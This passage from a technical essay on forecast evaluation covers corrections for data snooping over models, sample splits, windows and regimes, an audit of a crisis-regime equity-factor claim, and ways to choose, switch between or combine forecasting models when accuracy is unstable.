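With three regimes this is about 3.2, which looks like strong evidence even though the strategy has no skill. Each added regime improves the apparent result because the researcher again picks the luckiest of 20 models.

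Finding a different best model in each regime is also weak evidence that the models suit different conditions. If all 20 models are equally good in every regime, the chance that three regimes have three different best models is 19/20 × 18/20, or 86%.

As the fifth section noted, real models are rarely independent. If every pair of z-scores has a correlation of ρ, the expected highest z-score falls to 1.87 × √(1 − ρ), which is about 0.93 when ρ is 0.75. Counting models alone can therefore overstate the problem, so a good correction has to account for their correlation.

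### Searching over split dates

A researcher can also get a lucky result with only one model, by trying several dates for the start of the evaluation sample. Hansen and Timmermann (2012), in *Choice of Sample Split in Out-of-Sample Forecast Evaluation*, studied this for models that contain their benchmark as a special case and use an expanding window. Their test statistic is the total loss differential divided by the variance of the forecast errors. If the model has one extra predictor, which is useless, and the error variance is constant, then in large samples the statistic behaves like

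√(1 − ρ) × (Z₁² − Z₂²) + log ρ

where ρ is now the share of the data before the first forecast, and Z₁ and Z₂ are independent standard normal variables. The first term averages zero. The second is negative and reflects the cost of estimating a useless coefficient. If the evaluation starts halfway through the data, for example, the expected value is log 0.5 = −0.69.

The formula gives a valid test for any one split chosen in advance. Hansen and Timmermann calculated how often a useless model would pass the test at one or more splits between 10% and 90% of the way through the sample.

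| Nominal level of the test | One extra predictor | Five extra predictors |
|---|---|---|
| 1% | 3.7% | 5.5% |
| 5% | 15% | 22% |
| 10% | 25% | 38% |

False discoveries are most likely when the evaluation starts late. Searching only the splits between 80% and 90% of the sample raises the error rate of a 5% test above 10%. A likely reason is that late evaluation samples overlap less. Moving the start from 10% to 20% of the data keeps eight-ninths of the forecasts, so the result barely changes, whereas moving it from 80% to 90% discards half of them, so the result can change more by chance.

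To correct for the search, Hansen and Timmermann find the smallest p-value across all the splits and compare it with a stricter threshold. With one extra predictor, the smallest p-value must be below 1.3% to be significant at the 5% level. (They put the threshold below 0.1% for three or more predictors, but this is probably a misprint, because their own rejection rates imply about 1%.)

They applied the correction to monthly US stock returns from 1926 to 2010. A model that used the default spread had p-values below 5–10% when the evaluation began between the early 1950s and the early 1970s, but it was not significant with earlier or later starting dates. Its smallest p-value was 0.034, which rises above 10% after the correction, so the apparent success could easily have come from the choice of date. The dividend yield remained significant after the correction, with a smallest p-value below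 0.001. This fits poorly with the weak record of dividend ratios in the fifth section, and a correction for split dates doesn't account for the many other predictors that researchers have tried.

Even a researcher who uses only one split may benefit from other researchers' searches. Hansen and Timmermann point out that researchers as a group may have tried many starting dates, and that each may choose one that worked for others. Rossi also notes that out-of-sample tests do not fully protect against data mining.

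Starting the evaluation early reduces the risk of a false discovery and increases power, because there are more forecasts to score. Diebold concludes from Hansen and Timmermann's results that holding data back reduces power and, at least in the settings they studied, brings no extra benefit. This argument is strong when a researcher has specified one model in advance and its coefficients are stable. It is weaker when the researcher has searched through many models, because full-sample tests are also misleading unless they correct for that search.

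### Searching over estimation windows

Researchers can also search across rolling estimation window lengths for a favorable result. Published exchange-rate studies have used windows as different as 93, 120 and 216 months. In *Out-of-Sample Forecast Tests Robust to the Choice of Window Size*, Rossi and Inoue (2012) simulated samples of 200 observations, tried every window from 30 to 170 observations, and kept the most significant result. Tests with a nominal 5% level had actual error rates of 17.5% to 25%, depending on the test. Trying only five windows still gave error rates of 13% to 15%. Larger samples did not remove the problem.

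Using a single window can cause the opposite mistake. In one of Rossi and Inoue's simulations, a predictor worked for the first 80 of the 200 dates and then stopped. A test with a 40-observation window detected it 90% of the time. An 80-observation window detected it only 23% of the time, because the relation had ended by the time that window produced its first forecast.

Rossi and Inoue recommend calculating the test for every window size from 15% to 85% of the sample and comparing the largest statistic with a higher threshold. For a two-sided Diebold-Mariano test at the 5% level, the threshold rises from 1.96 to 2.754. In the simulation with the disappearing predictor, their corrected test for that type of model had a detection rate of 93.5%. Despite the higher threshold, it did better than many tests that used a single window size, because it could use whichever size suited the change.

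Rossi and Inoue applied tests that correct for the choice of window to monthly exchange rates from 1973 to 2008, with the random walk as the benchmark. Some of the models used interest-rate differences, and others used a rule linking interest rates to inflation and output. The corrected tests found more evidence of predictability than a single 120-month window did, mainly with short windows. A short window adapts faster, so this pattern suggests the relations were unstable. But the correction covers only the choice of window, and Rossi and Inoue warn that searching across countries and models is also data snooping.

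### Choosing regimes after seeing the errors

If a researcher splits the evaluation sample where the cumulative loss differential plot changes direction, the two sides will usually look different because the researcher chose the date using that plot. Even if accuracy never changed, searching every date in the middle 70% of the sample gives a roughly 40% chance of finding a difference with a t-statistic above 1.96. Keeping the error rate at 5% requires raising the threshold to nearly 3.

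The same calculation applies to a threshold on a state variable, since the researcher is splitting dates sorted by GDP growth or volatility instead of by time. The threshold test of Odendahl and colleagues, described in the third section, corrects for this search but not for trying several state variables and reporting only the one that gave a significant result. If a researcher tries five independent state variables and searches for the best threshold in each without correction, the chance of at least one false discovery is 1 − 0.6⁵, or about 92%.

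A search can produce false discoveries even if every regime label was available in real time. Regime labels that use future data, as in the original pockets study, are a separate problem.

### Requiring a model to win everywhere

Accepting a model only if it beats the benchmark in every subperiod rejects many good models. Suppose a model is better than the benchmark by a constant amount and has an expected t-statistic of 2 over the whole sample. The t-statistic grows with the square root of the number of forecasts, so its expected value in each of four equal subperiods is 2/√4 = 1. The model then has an 84% chance of beating the benchmark in any one subperiod, but only a 50% chance of beating it in all four.

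| Equal subperiods | Expected t-statistic in each | Chance that the better model leads in all | Chance that a useless model leads in all |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 2.00 | 98% | 50% |
| 2 | 1.41 | 85% | 25% |
| 4 | 1.00 | 50% | 6% |
| 10 | 0.63 | 5% | 0.1% |

The result depends heavily on how many subperiods the researcher uses. With ten, the better model has a 95% chance of losing at least one, even though its advantage never changes. Requiring a significant win in every subperiod is far stricter. With four subperiods and a threshold of 1.96, the better model would pass in fewer than one in a thousand samples.

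Leading in all four subperiods is evidence in a model's favour, since a useless model does it only 6% of the time. But when the advantage is constant, the overall t-statistic is better at detecting it. Accepting a model if its overall t-statistic is above 1.53 also accepts a useless model 6% of the time, but it accepts the better model 68% of the time, compared with 50% when the model must lead in all four subperiods.

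The problem is worse for stock returns. The perfect forecaster in the first section, with a monthly R² of 0.43%, had an expected t-statistic of only 0.36 per decade. It would beat the benchmark in all four decades of a 40-year sample about 17% of the time, so a researcher who required a win in every decade would reject it about 83% of the time.

### Small regimes and the worst-regime rule

A related rule chooses the model with the highest accuracy in its worst regime. This appeals to investors who fear a large loss, but the worst result often comes from the regime with the noisiest estimate.

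Suppose a sample contains 216 calm months and 24 crisis months. As in earlier sections, the loss differential has a standard deviation of 8 in calm months and 40 in crisis months. The standard error of the mean is then 8/√216 = 0.5 in calm months and 40/√24 = 8.2 in crisis months. Suppose also that model A has a true advantage of 1 over the benchmark in both regimes and model B has none, so A is the better choice in both.

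If the estimates for the two models are independent, the worst-regime rule selects B about 36% of the time. A rule that selects the model with the higher mean loss differential chooses B 23% of the time when applied to all 240 months and 10% of the time when applied to only the calm months. The crisis months add so much noise that including them makes the choice worse.

Ignoring the crisis months works here only because A's advantage is the same in both regimes. If that advantage might differ in a crisis, it can't be estimated from the calm months, and an investor may have good reason to care most about crises. Reporting a standard error with each regime's result at least shows how imprecise an estimate from 24 volatile months is.

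### An audit of a crisis-regime claim

The audit of one study of stock-market factors shows how several of these problems can combine. In *Regime-Dependent Predictive Structure Between Equity Factors*, Lee (2026) examined six factors in daily US data from 1990 to 2024. A Markov-switching model divided the days into normal, elevated and crisis regimes, with 14% of days in crisis. Within each regime, Lee tested whether one factor's recent returns helped predict another factor beyond what that factor's own past returns could predict.

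The main finding was that the value factor (returns on cheap shares minus returns on expensive ones) helped predict the size factor (returns on small companies minus returns on large ones) in crises but not in normal conditions. The p-value was 0.00002. Lee then checked six periods of market stress and reported that the pattern held in five.

Lee later audited this work in *Source Exclusion in Regime-Gated Forecasting*. The original rule for success required a p-value below 0.10 for value predicting size and above 0.10 for size predicting value.

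| Episode | Value predicts size | Size predicts value | Counted originally | Meets the rule |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2008 financial crisis | 0.077 | 0.680 | Yes | Yes |
| 2011 European debt crisis | 0.020 | 0.081 | Yes | No |
| 2015 China episode | 0.104 | 0.194 | Yes | No |
| 2018 volatility shock | 0.055 | 0.559 | Yes | Yes |
| 2020 pandemic | 0.031 | 0.114 | Yes | Yes |
| 2022 rate rises | 0.711 | 0.049 | No | No |

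Only three of the six episodes meet the rule. Even three would be impressive in new data. If there were no relation and the two p-values were independent, each episode would have a 9% chance of meeting the rule, and the chance that at least three of the six would meet it would be only about 1%.

But Lee had already used the same episodes to estimate the regimes and to choose this pair of factors from 30 ordered pairs. A simplified calculation shows why this matters. A p-value of 0.00002 corresponds to a one-sided z-score of about 4.1. If a researcher divides the data behind that score into six equal, independent parts, the parts' z-scores must average 4.1/√6 = 1.7, because they combine to give the original score. We would expect about four of the six to pass a one-sided 10% test, even if the original result were pure luck. Success in the parts therefore adds almost no evidence beyond the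 original result.

Multiple testing across factor pairs and regimes does not fully explain the original p-value of 0.00002. Testing 30 pairs in three regimes makes 90 tests, and multiplying the p-value by 90 still gives about 0.002. According to the audit, this correction leaves out other choices, such as the number of lags. Lee could not reproduce the p-value because the original code and intermediate results were no longer available.

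The audit then tested forecasts directly. Lee fitted each model using only past data, then predicted the size factor on 3,774 days from 2010 to 2024, with and without the value factor. Adding the value factor made the forecasts slightly worse in all three main models, and always forecasting a return of zero beat all of them. The value factor also didn't help when Lee gave more weight to days that the model had expected to be highly volatile. But about 68% of that weight fell in 2020–2022, so the weighted results mostly describe those years.

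In a wider test, Lee examined every factor pair in four regions with several models and regime weightings, for a total of 2,400 comparisons. For January 2025 to August 2026, all 2,400 confidence intervals included zero after a correction for multiple testing. This is weak evidence that the factors have no predictive value, because the intervals were typically more than 100 times as wide as the estimated effects. In simulations with the same correction and about as many days as the US data, the method never detected weak effects. It detected strong effects in 68% of samples when the data were independent, but never when the data were persistent or changed abruptly.

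The audit justifies withdrawing the claim that the crisis pattern had been validated, but it cannot show that the pattern is absent, because the correction that prevents false discoveries would also make the tests miss most real patterns.

### Correcting for the number of models

Halbert White's reality check, published in 2000, tests whether the best of many models really beats the benchmark. Hansen and Timmermann describe it as a way to adjust the critical value for having searched across models. It works by resampling the data:

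1. Calculate each model's mean loss differential and record the largest.
2. Build an artificial sample by drawing blocks of consecutive dates at random, using the same dates for every model.
3. Subtract each model's original mean from its mean in the artificial sample, so that no model has a built-in advantage, and record the largest result.
4. Repeat many times, and reject if the original maximum is above 95% of the artificial ones.

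Using the same dates for every model preserves the correlation between models, so adding near-copies of one model raises the threshold very little. A simple count would instead treat each copy as a separate attempt. To cover regimes as well, the researcher can keep each date's regime label and take the maximum over all combinations of model and regime.

Including very bad or very volatile models can make the reality check less likely to detect a model that beats the benchmark. Peter Hansen's 2005 test of superior predictive ability divides each model's mean performance relative to the benchmark by its standard error and reduces the influence of models that did much worse than the benchmark. This usually gives it more power than the reality check.

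Correcting for multiple comparisons makes real skill harder to detect. With 20 independent models, the one-sided 5% threshold for the highest z-score is about 2.80. Testing the same models in three regimes gives 60 combinations and raises the threshold to about 3.14. Suppose a model has an expected z-score of 2 in one regime. A single test planned in advance would detect its advantage 64% of the time, but the detection rate falls to 21% with a threshold of 2.80 and 13% with a threshold of 3.14.

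Both tests also need a complete list of the models the researcher tried. They take the start of the evaluation sample as given, so they don't correct for a search over split dates. The resampling also assumes that the loss differentials behave the same way throughout the sample. That is a poor assumption if accuracy is changing, which is often why the researcher divided the sample.

The model confidence set of Peter Hansen, Asger Lunde and James Nason doesn't need a benchmark. The researcher starts with every model and tests whether they are all equally accurate. If the test rejects equal accuracy, the researcher removes the worst model and repeats the test until it no longer rejects. In large samples, a 95% set contains the best model at least 95% of the time.

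With noisy data, a model confidence set may contain nearly every model. That result is more informative than naming a winner when the evidence can't identify one. A researcher who builds a separate 95% set in each of three independent regimes should expect all three sets to contain the best model for their regime only about 86% of the time. Using 98.3% sets raises that figure to about 95% but keeps more models.

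### Testing a model in every state

Li, Liao and Quaedvlieg (2022), in *Conditional Superior Predictive Ability*, provide a more careful version of the rule that a model must win everywhere. Their null hypothesis is that the benchmark's expected loss is no higher than any competitor's, whatever the state of the market:

expected loss differential, given S = s, ≤ 0, for every competitor and every value of s

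where S is a state variable such as expected volatility. The test estimates how each competitor's expected loss differential varies with S, and finds the point where the evidence against the benchmark is strongest. The critical value allows for the search over competitors and states. A rejection means that at least one competitor was better in at least one state, even if the benchmark was better on average.

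Li and colleagues test each model in turn as the benchmark and use those that pass to form a confidence set for the method that is best in every state. They remove a model only if another beats it in some state by more than chance would explain, whereas the simple rule removes a model whenever another beats it in any state, however small or noisy the difference.

*Replicating Li et al. (2022)*, from forecastdom, compares six models' forecasts of the variance of individual shares. It uses the previous day's VIX as the state variable so that the state is available in real time. The VIX is an index of expected US stock-market volatility calculated from option prices.

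If very high values of the VIX are rare, the estimates there will be noisy, and a model may survive despite a serious weakness. The set of surviving models can also be empty, which suggests that no single model is best in every state. As with the Giacomini-White test, the results depend heavily on whether the researcher chose the right state variable in advance.

### Testing the selection procedure

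The probability of backtest overfitting, developed by David Bailey, Jonathan Borwein, Marcos López de Prado and Qiji Jim Zhu, measures how well the procedure for choosing a model works, whereas the methods above compare particular models. The researcher divides the sample into an even number of equal blocks and lists every way of choosing half of them. With 16 blocks, there are 12,870 ways. For each, the researcher picks the model that performs best in the chosen half and finds its rank in the other half. The estimated probability of overfitting is the share of cases in which that model ranks below the median in the other half.

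If all the models are equally good and their results are independent over time, this probability should be about 50%, since the winner in one half has no advantage in the other. A much lower figure suggests that past winners tend to keep doing well.

The measure uses only ranks, so a low probability doesn't mean that the chosen model beats the benchmark. It might just be the best of several poor models. A high probability can arise when all the models are good and similarly accurate.

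Mixing the blocks can also hide instability in the forecasts. In many of the combinations, the researcher chooses a model using later data and tests it on earlier data. Suppose one model was best until 2000 and another has been best since. Most combinations contain blocks from both periods in each half, so the selection procedure can look reliable even though a forecaster choosing in 2000 would have picked the wrong model. Repeating the selection in date order would reveal the problem, but with far fewer splits.

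### Fixed splits and an untouched final period

The simplest protection is to choose the models, subperiods, regimes and loss function before looking at any results. The researcher then needs to correct only for the comparisons planned in advance. Publishing a dated plan lets others check that it didn't change. The researcher should also identify the most important comparison in the plan, because a plan with hundreds of equally important tests still needs a large correction.

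Even a fixed plan gives only partial protection when the data are historical. Anyone dividing US returns into subperiods today already knows about the crashes of 1987 and 2008, and probably knows which predictors worked around those dates. The planned split date can also miss the real change in accuracy.

Researchers can also leave a final period untouched until they have chosen one model, then test that model on it once. If they instead test 20 models on the final period and report the best, its expected z-score is again 1.87. Revising the model after a bad result and retesting it on the same period creates the same problem.

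It can be hard to show that a final period is untouched. Lee fixed the plan for the audit before evaluating any forecasts for 2025 and 2026, but did not certify those years as untouched. The original US data file already contained them, and Lee could not rule out having seen them in other work. The plan was timestamped in Lee's own code repository but not registered with an outside body.

Testing only on a final period also reduces power. If a model has an expected t-statistic of 2 over 40 years, its expected t-statistic over the last ten is 1, and a one-sided 5% test would detect its advantage only 26% of the time. The final period may also contain no crisis, in which case it can't be used to test a claim about crises. Lee did not set aside a test period in the original study, explaining that splitting the rare crisis days would have left too few in either part.

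Holding data back can also lead to a worse choice of model. Diebold (2017) discusses work on the inefficiency of using split samples to choose forecasting models, which found that bagging can greatly reduce the problem. Bagging repeats the selection and fitting on many random resamples of the data and averages the resulting forecasts, so the outcome doesn't depend on a single lucky split. But averaging doesn't provide an independent test, so a researcher who uses bagging to choose a forecast still needs new data to measure its accuracy.

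## Which model should be used when accuracy is unstable?

A forecaster has to choose a forecast for next month even when the tests can't identify the best model. If accuracy changes over time, the model that was more accurate in the past may not be more accurate next. Giacomini and White argued in 2003 that the standard tests evaluate past accuracy and are not necessarily useful for choosing a forecast in real time.

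Giacomini and Rossi (2014), in *Forecasting in Nonstationary Environments*, plotted the relative accuracy of US inflation forecasts from the Federal Reserve and from a survey of professional forecasters. The Federal Reserve was more accurate for most of the 1970s and 1980s, but the survey caught up in the 1990s and was at times more accurate. Someone choosing by average accuracy would have kept using the Federal Reserve's forecasts after they had lost their advantage.

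There are five common responses to unstable accuracy:

| Response | Works best when |
|---|---|
| Keep the model with the best average | Accuracy is stable, or the future mix of regimes will resemble the past one |
| Switch by regime | Forecasters can recognise regimes in time and know which model suits each |
| Combine forecasts | Each forecast is better at times, but nobody can tell when |
| Refit on shorter or weighted windows | The relation has changed a lot, and the change will last |
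| Choose for the costliest regime | Errors in that regime cost far more, and there are enough data to compare models there |

### Adjusting the average for the future

Average accuracy over the test sample is a good guide to which model to use if the future contains the same mix of regimes. If the forecaster expects a different mix, they should weight each regime's accuracy by its expected future share of months instead of its past share.

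In the calm and crisis example, the model's mean loss differential was +0.5 in calm months and −3 in crisis months. If the forecaster expects crises to take up 15% of future months, the expected differential is 0.85 × 0.5 − 0.15 × 3 = −0.025, which very slightly favours the benchmark. But the standard errors from the decade with 12 crisis months give this estimate a standard error of about 1.85, so the data are of little use in choosing between the model and the benchmark.

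To find the out-of-sample R² for a new mix of recession and expansion months, the forecaster reweights the two models' squared errors and then takes the ratio. In Siliverstovs's results for Canada, described in the second section, the R² was 1.30% in a sample with about 11% recession months. If accuracy within recessions and expansions stayed the same, the R² would be about 0.3% with 7% recession months and 4.3% with 25%. It would be negative with fewer than about 6%.

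The right mix also depends on how long the forecaster will use the model. Suppose crises last a year on average and make up 10% of months in the long run. In a calm month, the chance that a crisis starts the next month is then about 0.9%. A forecaster who can choose again every month should therefore use the model now, while one who must commit for decades should plan for crises in 10% of months.

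### Switching by regime

Suppose the forecaster uses the model in months labelled calm and the benchmark in months labelled crisis. The labels are right with probability p in both regimes, and w is the share of crisis months. The expected loss differential against always using the benchmark is

(1 − w) × 0.5 × p − w × 3 × (1 − p)

The first term is the gain from using the model in correctly labelled calm months. The second is the loss from using it in crisis months mislabelled as calm.

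In the decade with 108 calm and 12 crisis months, this equals 0.75p − 0.3. Always using the model gives +0.15, so switching is better only if p is above 60%. In the decade with 96 calm and 24 crisis months, this equals p − 0.6. Always using the benchmark is better than always using the model in that decade, and switching beats the benchmark only if p is again above 60%.

The model is worth using only when the chance of a crisis is below one in seven. When labels are right 60% of the time, that chance is exactly one in seven for months labelled crisis in the first decade and for months labelled calm in the second. Both decades therefore have the same threshold, and acting on the labels improves the forecast only if they are right more than 60% of the time.

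In practice, labels are often wrong because they arrive late. Suppose the 12 crisis months of the first decade form a single crisis, and the labels change d months late at both its start and its end. Switching then beats always using the model if d is 10 or less. If the second decade has two year-long crises, switching beats always using the benchmark only if d is 6 or less. The official announcement of the recession that began in December 2007 came 12 months later, which would have been too late in either case.

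This calculation assumes the forecaster knows which model suits each regime. With only the first decade's data, the estimated differential would have the right sign about 74% of the time in calm months and 60% of the time in crisis months. The forecaster would choose the right model for both regimes only about 45% of the time.

Switching between models is more promising for volatility forecasts. In Zhong's 2026 comparison, a neural network was better on days of low and medium volatility, and GARCH-t was better on highly volatile days. If each group holds a third of the days, perfect switching would reduce the loss from about 0.46 to 0.22. To beat always using the network, a forecaster would need to classify days as highly volatile or not with about 59% accuracy. That seems achievable because volatility is persistent. However, these figures are rough because Zhong sorted the days by realised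 volatility and reported medians across funds.

The evidence is weaker for stock returns. The repaired pockets method switches between a model and the historical mean. Its gains after 1990 were not significant once the 2025 follow-up included realistic trading costs.

Another way to switch is to let one model's coefficients change with the regime. Boot and Pick (2014), in *Optimal forecasts from Markov switching models*, note that such models often fit past data well but forecast worse than simple benchmarks, including for exchange rates, house prices and US output. One reason is that the usual method estimates each regime's coefficients mainly from the dates in that regime, and there may be few of them.

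Boot and Pick show that using some data from the other regimes can make forecasts more accurate. Suppose a forecaster has 50 observations, knows that five belong to the current regime, and forecasts the next value with a weighted average of the observations. If the regimes have the same mean and variance, the best weights reduce the expected squared error by 15% compared with using only those five. If the means differ by one standard deviation, the reduction is about 3%. When the forecaster is unsure which regime each date belongs to, allowing for that uncertainty improves accuracy further, even in large samples. In a test on 124 quarters of US output, Boot and Pick's weights significantly improved on the standard Markov-switching forecast.

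### Predicting the next loss differential

Giacomini and White's decision rule replaces the regime label with a forecast of the loss differential:

1. For each past forecast, record the loss differential and some information that was available when the forecast was made, such as recent volatility or the previous loss differential.
2. Regress the loss differentials on that information.
3. Put today's values into the fitted equation to predict the next loss differential.
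4. Use the model if the prediction is above a threshold c, and the benchmark if it is below.

Setting c to zero selects the forecast with the lower predicted loss. A forecaster who finds it burdensome to change models could set c higher, so as to leave the benchmark only when the predicted reduction in loss is larger.

Unlike a simple label, this rule accounts for how much each model gains or loses. If q is the probability that next month is a crisis month, the predicted differential in the example is 0.5 − 3.5q. At q = 30%, the month is more likely to be calm, but the predicted differential is −0.55, so the forecaster should use the benchmark.

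Giacomini and White also suggest plotting the predicted differentials and calculating how often the rule would have chosen each forecast. These results describe the past but don't test the rule, because the regression coefficients were estimated on those same dates. To test the rule, the researcher must apply it out of sample and measure the accuracy of the forecasts it selects. The regression can also perform badly when a few extreme losses dominate it.

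### Two rankings that can disagree

Richter and Smetanina (2020), in *Forecast Evaluation and Selection in Unstable Environments*, rank models separately by past accuracy and by the probability of being more accurate next period. They first estimate how the mean and standard deviation of the loss differential change over time, allowing each differential to depend on recent ones. To rank past accuracy, they divide the estimated mean by the estimated standard deviation at each date and average the ratios. To rank models for the next period, they estimate the probability that one model will have the smaller loss. They recommend selecting a model only if this probability is above 50% and its confidence interval excludes 50%.

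Richter and Smetanina applied both rankings to forecasts of the daily variance of IBM shares, using data from 2006 to 2017. The two GARCH models differed only in whether they assumed normal or fatter-tailed shocks. Diebold-Mariano tests favoured one model, the other or neither, depending on where the evaluation started. Over nearly the whole sample, their own test found no difference in past accuracy (p = 0.86). But at the end of the sample, the fat-tailed model had only a 31% chance of being more accurate the next day, with an interval from 21% to 37%. They therefore chose the normal model for that day, although the fat-tailed model had been more likely to be the better one on most earlier dates. As they acknowledge, the next-period ranking is noisier and depends on where the sample ends.

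Neither ranking necessarily selects the forecast with the lowest expected squared error. A model that is better by 1 in 60% of months and worse by 3 in the other 40% is more likely to be better next month, but its mean loss differential is −0.6. Richter and Smetanina prefer the probability because it doesn't depend on the scale of the loss, but an investor who suffers large losses needs to consider their size.

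The past ranking gives less weight to volatile periods, which can also change the result. In the decade with 24 crisis months, the ordinary mean is −0.20, which favours the benchmark. Standardising with the earlier standard deviations of 8 and 40 gives an average of 0.8 × 0.5/8 − 0.2 × 3/40 = +0.035, which favours the model.

The method also doesn't apply when one model contains the other as a special case. This rules out the usual comparison of a stock-return predictor with the historical mean.

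### Combining forecasts

Averaging two forecasts can beat both of them without any regime labels. For any two forecasts f and g,

squared error of their average = average of their squared errors − (f − g)²/4

The average of two forecasts has a lower squared error than the mean of their squared errors, unless the forecasts are identical. Over a sample, the average is more accurate than both forecasts if their mean squared errors differ by less than half the mean squared difference between the forecasts.

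In the return model used for the calm and crisis example, the mean squared gap is 0.5 in calm months and 3 in crisis months. The equally weighted average then has a loss differential against the benchmark of +0.375 in calm months and −0.75 in crisis months. The table compares this average with the other choices.

| Expected loss differential against the benchmark | 108 calm, 12 crisis | 96 calm, 24 crisis |
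|---|---|---|
| Always the model | +0.15 | −0.20 |
| Switching, labels right 60% of the time | +0.15 | 0.00 |
| Switching, labels right 75% of the time | +0.26 | +0.15 |
| Switching, labels always right | +0.45 | +0.40 |
| Average of model and benchmark | +0.26 | +0.15 |

Averaging the model and the benchmark beats either one alone in each decade. Switching between them beats averaging only if the labels are right more than 75% of the time. The best fixed weight on the model is 0.6 in the first decade and 0.4 in the second, but these weights improve on equal weights by only about 0.01. Averaging works well here because the model overreacts in crises, and halving its signal reduces the damage by three-quarters. If the relation had held in crises too, averaging would have given up a quarter of the model's advantage.

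In her 2021 survey, Rossi concludes that forecast combinations and Bayesian shrinkage are also consistently among the best methods in real forecasts of many variables. Bayesian shrinkage pulls estimated coefficients towards values that seemed reasonable before the researcher saw the data, often zero. Most of this evidence comes from macroeconomic series, such as output and inflation, so it is less certain how well the result carries over to stock returns.

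Forecasters can also weight models by their past accuracy or drop the worst ones before averaging. This helps if some models are reliably poor, but estimating the weights adds noise, and past accuracy may be a poor guide to future accuracy when accuracy is unstable. Equal weights are a sensible starting point when all the candidates are plausible, but including many useless models would leave less weight on the good ones.

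### Refitting on shorter or weighted windows

If the relation itself has changed, the forecaster can fit the model to more recent data. Giacomini and Rossi report that testing for a break and discarding all the data before it produces poor forecasts in practice, because the estimated break date may be wrong and the remaining sample is often too small to estimate the coefficients precisely.

A forecast of an average return shows how large a change must be before old data become harmful. Suppose the true mean changed by δ, with m observations before the change and n after it. All have the same standard deviation, σ, and are independent. Discarding the old data reduces the expected squared error only if

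|δ| > σ × √(1/m + 1/n)

The annual US equity premium has a standard deviation of about 17.8 points. With 40 years of data before a change and 10 after it, the threshold is 6.3 points. The historical premium was 4.85%, so even if it fell to zero, this criterion would not justify discarding the first 40 years.

A compromise is to keep old data but give them less weight. With exponential weights, an observation j months old gets a weight proportional to e^(−j/R). If R is 60, a return from five years ago counts 37% as much as the latest one. Rossi describes work by Pesaran, Pick and Pranovich showing that such weights are optimal for small, continuous changes under certain assumptions. For a large break with a known date, the best weights instead take one value before the break and another after it.

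Forecasters don't usually know which kind of change they face. They can choose a window length by testing several on recent data, or average the forecasts from windows of many lengths. Pesaran and Timmermann found in simulations that averaging did well, especially when breaks were small and hard to detect. Rossi reports that it has also performed well on real data.

Shorter windows are less useful for brief, recurring regimes. If crises last a year, a five-year window contains mostly calm months when a crisis ends, and it keeps some crisis months for years afterwards. For such regimes, forecasters can give more weight to older data from similar conditions, a method that Rossi also discusses. But they must recognise the current regime, as with switching.

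### Choosing for the costliest regime

An investor with large debts may be ruined by a bad forecast in a crisis but barely affected by one in a calm month, so even squared error may not give crises enough weight. If the investor multiplies crisis losses by k, the weighted differential in the decade with 12 crisis months is 0.9 × 0.5 − 0.1 × 3 × k, which is negative when k is above 1.5. An investor who considers crisis losses twice as important should choose the benchmark, even though the model has the better unweighted average.

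Putting the cost into the loss function is better than choosing the model with the best result in its worst regime, because it still counts the calm months and requires the investor to state how much a crisis matters. But when k is large, the choice depends almost entirely on a few noisy months, so the investor may do better to take less risk than to rely on finding the right crisis model.

### Should a significance test decide?

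Many researchers keep the benchmark unless a model beats it significantly. Kunst (2003), in *Testing for Relative Predictive Accuracy*, objects that hypothesis tests are not designed for choosing a forecast, which is a decision. The forecaster has to use one of the models, and there may be no reason to favor the simpler one by default. Exactly equal accuracy is also implausible from the start, since different approximations to a complicated economy will rarely have identical expected losses.

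Kunst adds that out-of-sample comparison already penalises unnecessary complexity, because extra coefficients add estimation error to the forecasts, so requiring significance as well penalises it twice. In one simulation, he compared two simple models using ten forecasts and a 5% Diebold-Mariano test. On average across the processes he considered, the test would be inconclusive about 90% of the time. Ten forecasts are very few, but Kunst's main objection is that significance testing is the wrong way to choose a forecasting model, even if the test's power could be improved.

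In Kunst's own simulations, adding the significance test generally produced better forecasts than choosing the model with the lowest error in a short trial period. The default model gave robust forecasts, and the test stopped the forecaster from abandoning it when another model got a lucky result. But when Kunst used a less suitable default, the test made forecasts worse for some processes. The benefit came from having a good default, and there was nothing special about the 5% significance level.

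Costantini and Kunst (2018), in *On Using Predictive-ability Tests in the Selection of Time-series Prediction Models*, call the added test a "simplicity booster" that may help in small samples but has no benefit in large ones. They compare it with the Akaike information criterion, which aims to select models that predict well by scoring each on its fit minus a penalty for each coefficient. For one extra coefficient in a large sample, using that criterion is equivalent to testing at a significance level of almost 16%, which is much less strict than 5%.

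A forecaster can instead set the threshold using experience with similar models. Suppose that the true loss differentials of comparable predictors average −0.2, with a standard deviation of 0.5, and that both they and the estimation errors are normally distributed. If a new model's estimated differential has a standard error of 1, its expected true differential is positive only when the estimate is above 0.8. This rule is stricter than choosing whichever model did better, but much looser than requiring a t-statistic of 1.96. The threshold should be higher if most similar predictors have failed, and the forecaster should also allow for having picked the best of many candidates.

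Significance tests remain useful for checking claims that a model is better than its benchmark. A reasonable default forecast of next month's stock returns is an average of the forecasts from the benchmark and a few plausible models, with a large weight on the benchmark. Switching away from that average should require real-time evidence that switching has improved forecasts in the past.

### What a forecast evaluation should report

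- The benchmark, loss function, estimation window and evaluation dates, and how many alternatives the researcher tried.
- A plot of the cumulative loss differential.
- The mean loss of both the model and the benchmark in each subperiod or regime, so that readers can apply their own regime mix.
- The number of forecasts and separate episodes in each regime, with a standard error for the mean loss differential.
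- A direct test of whether the loss differential changed, in addition to any tests within each part.
- Whether each regime label was available when the forecast was made.
- The regime mix at which the preferred model changes.
- The accuracy of a simple average of the model and the benchmark.
- For any switching rule, its results in date order using only past data, including trading costs if the claim is about profits.
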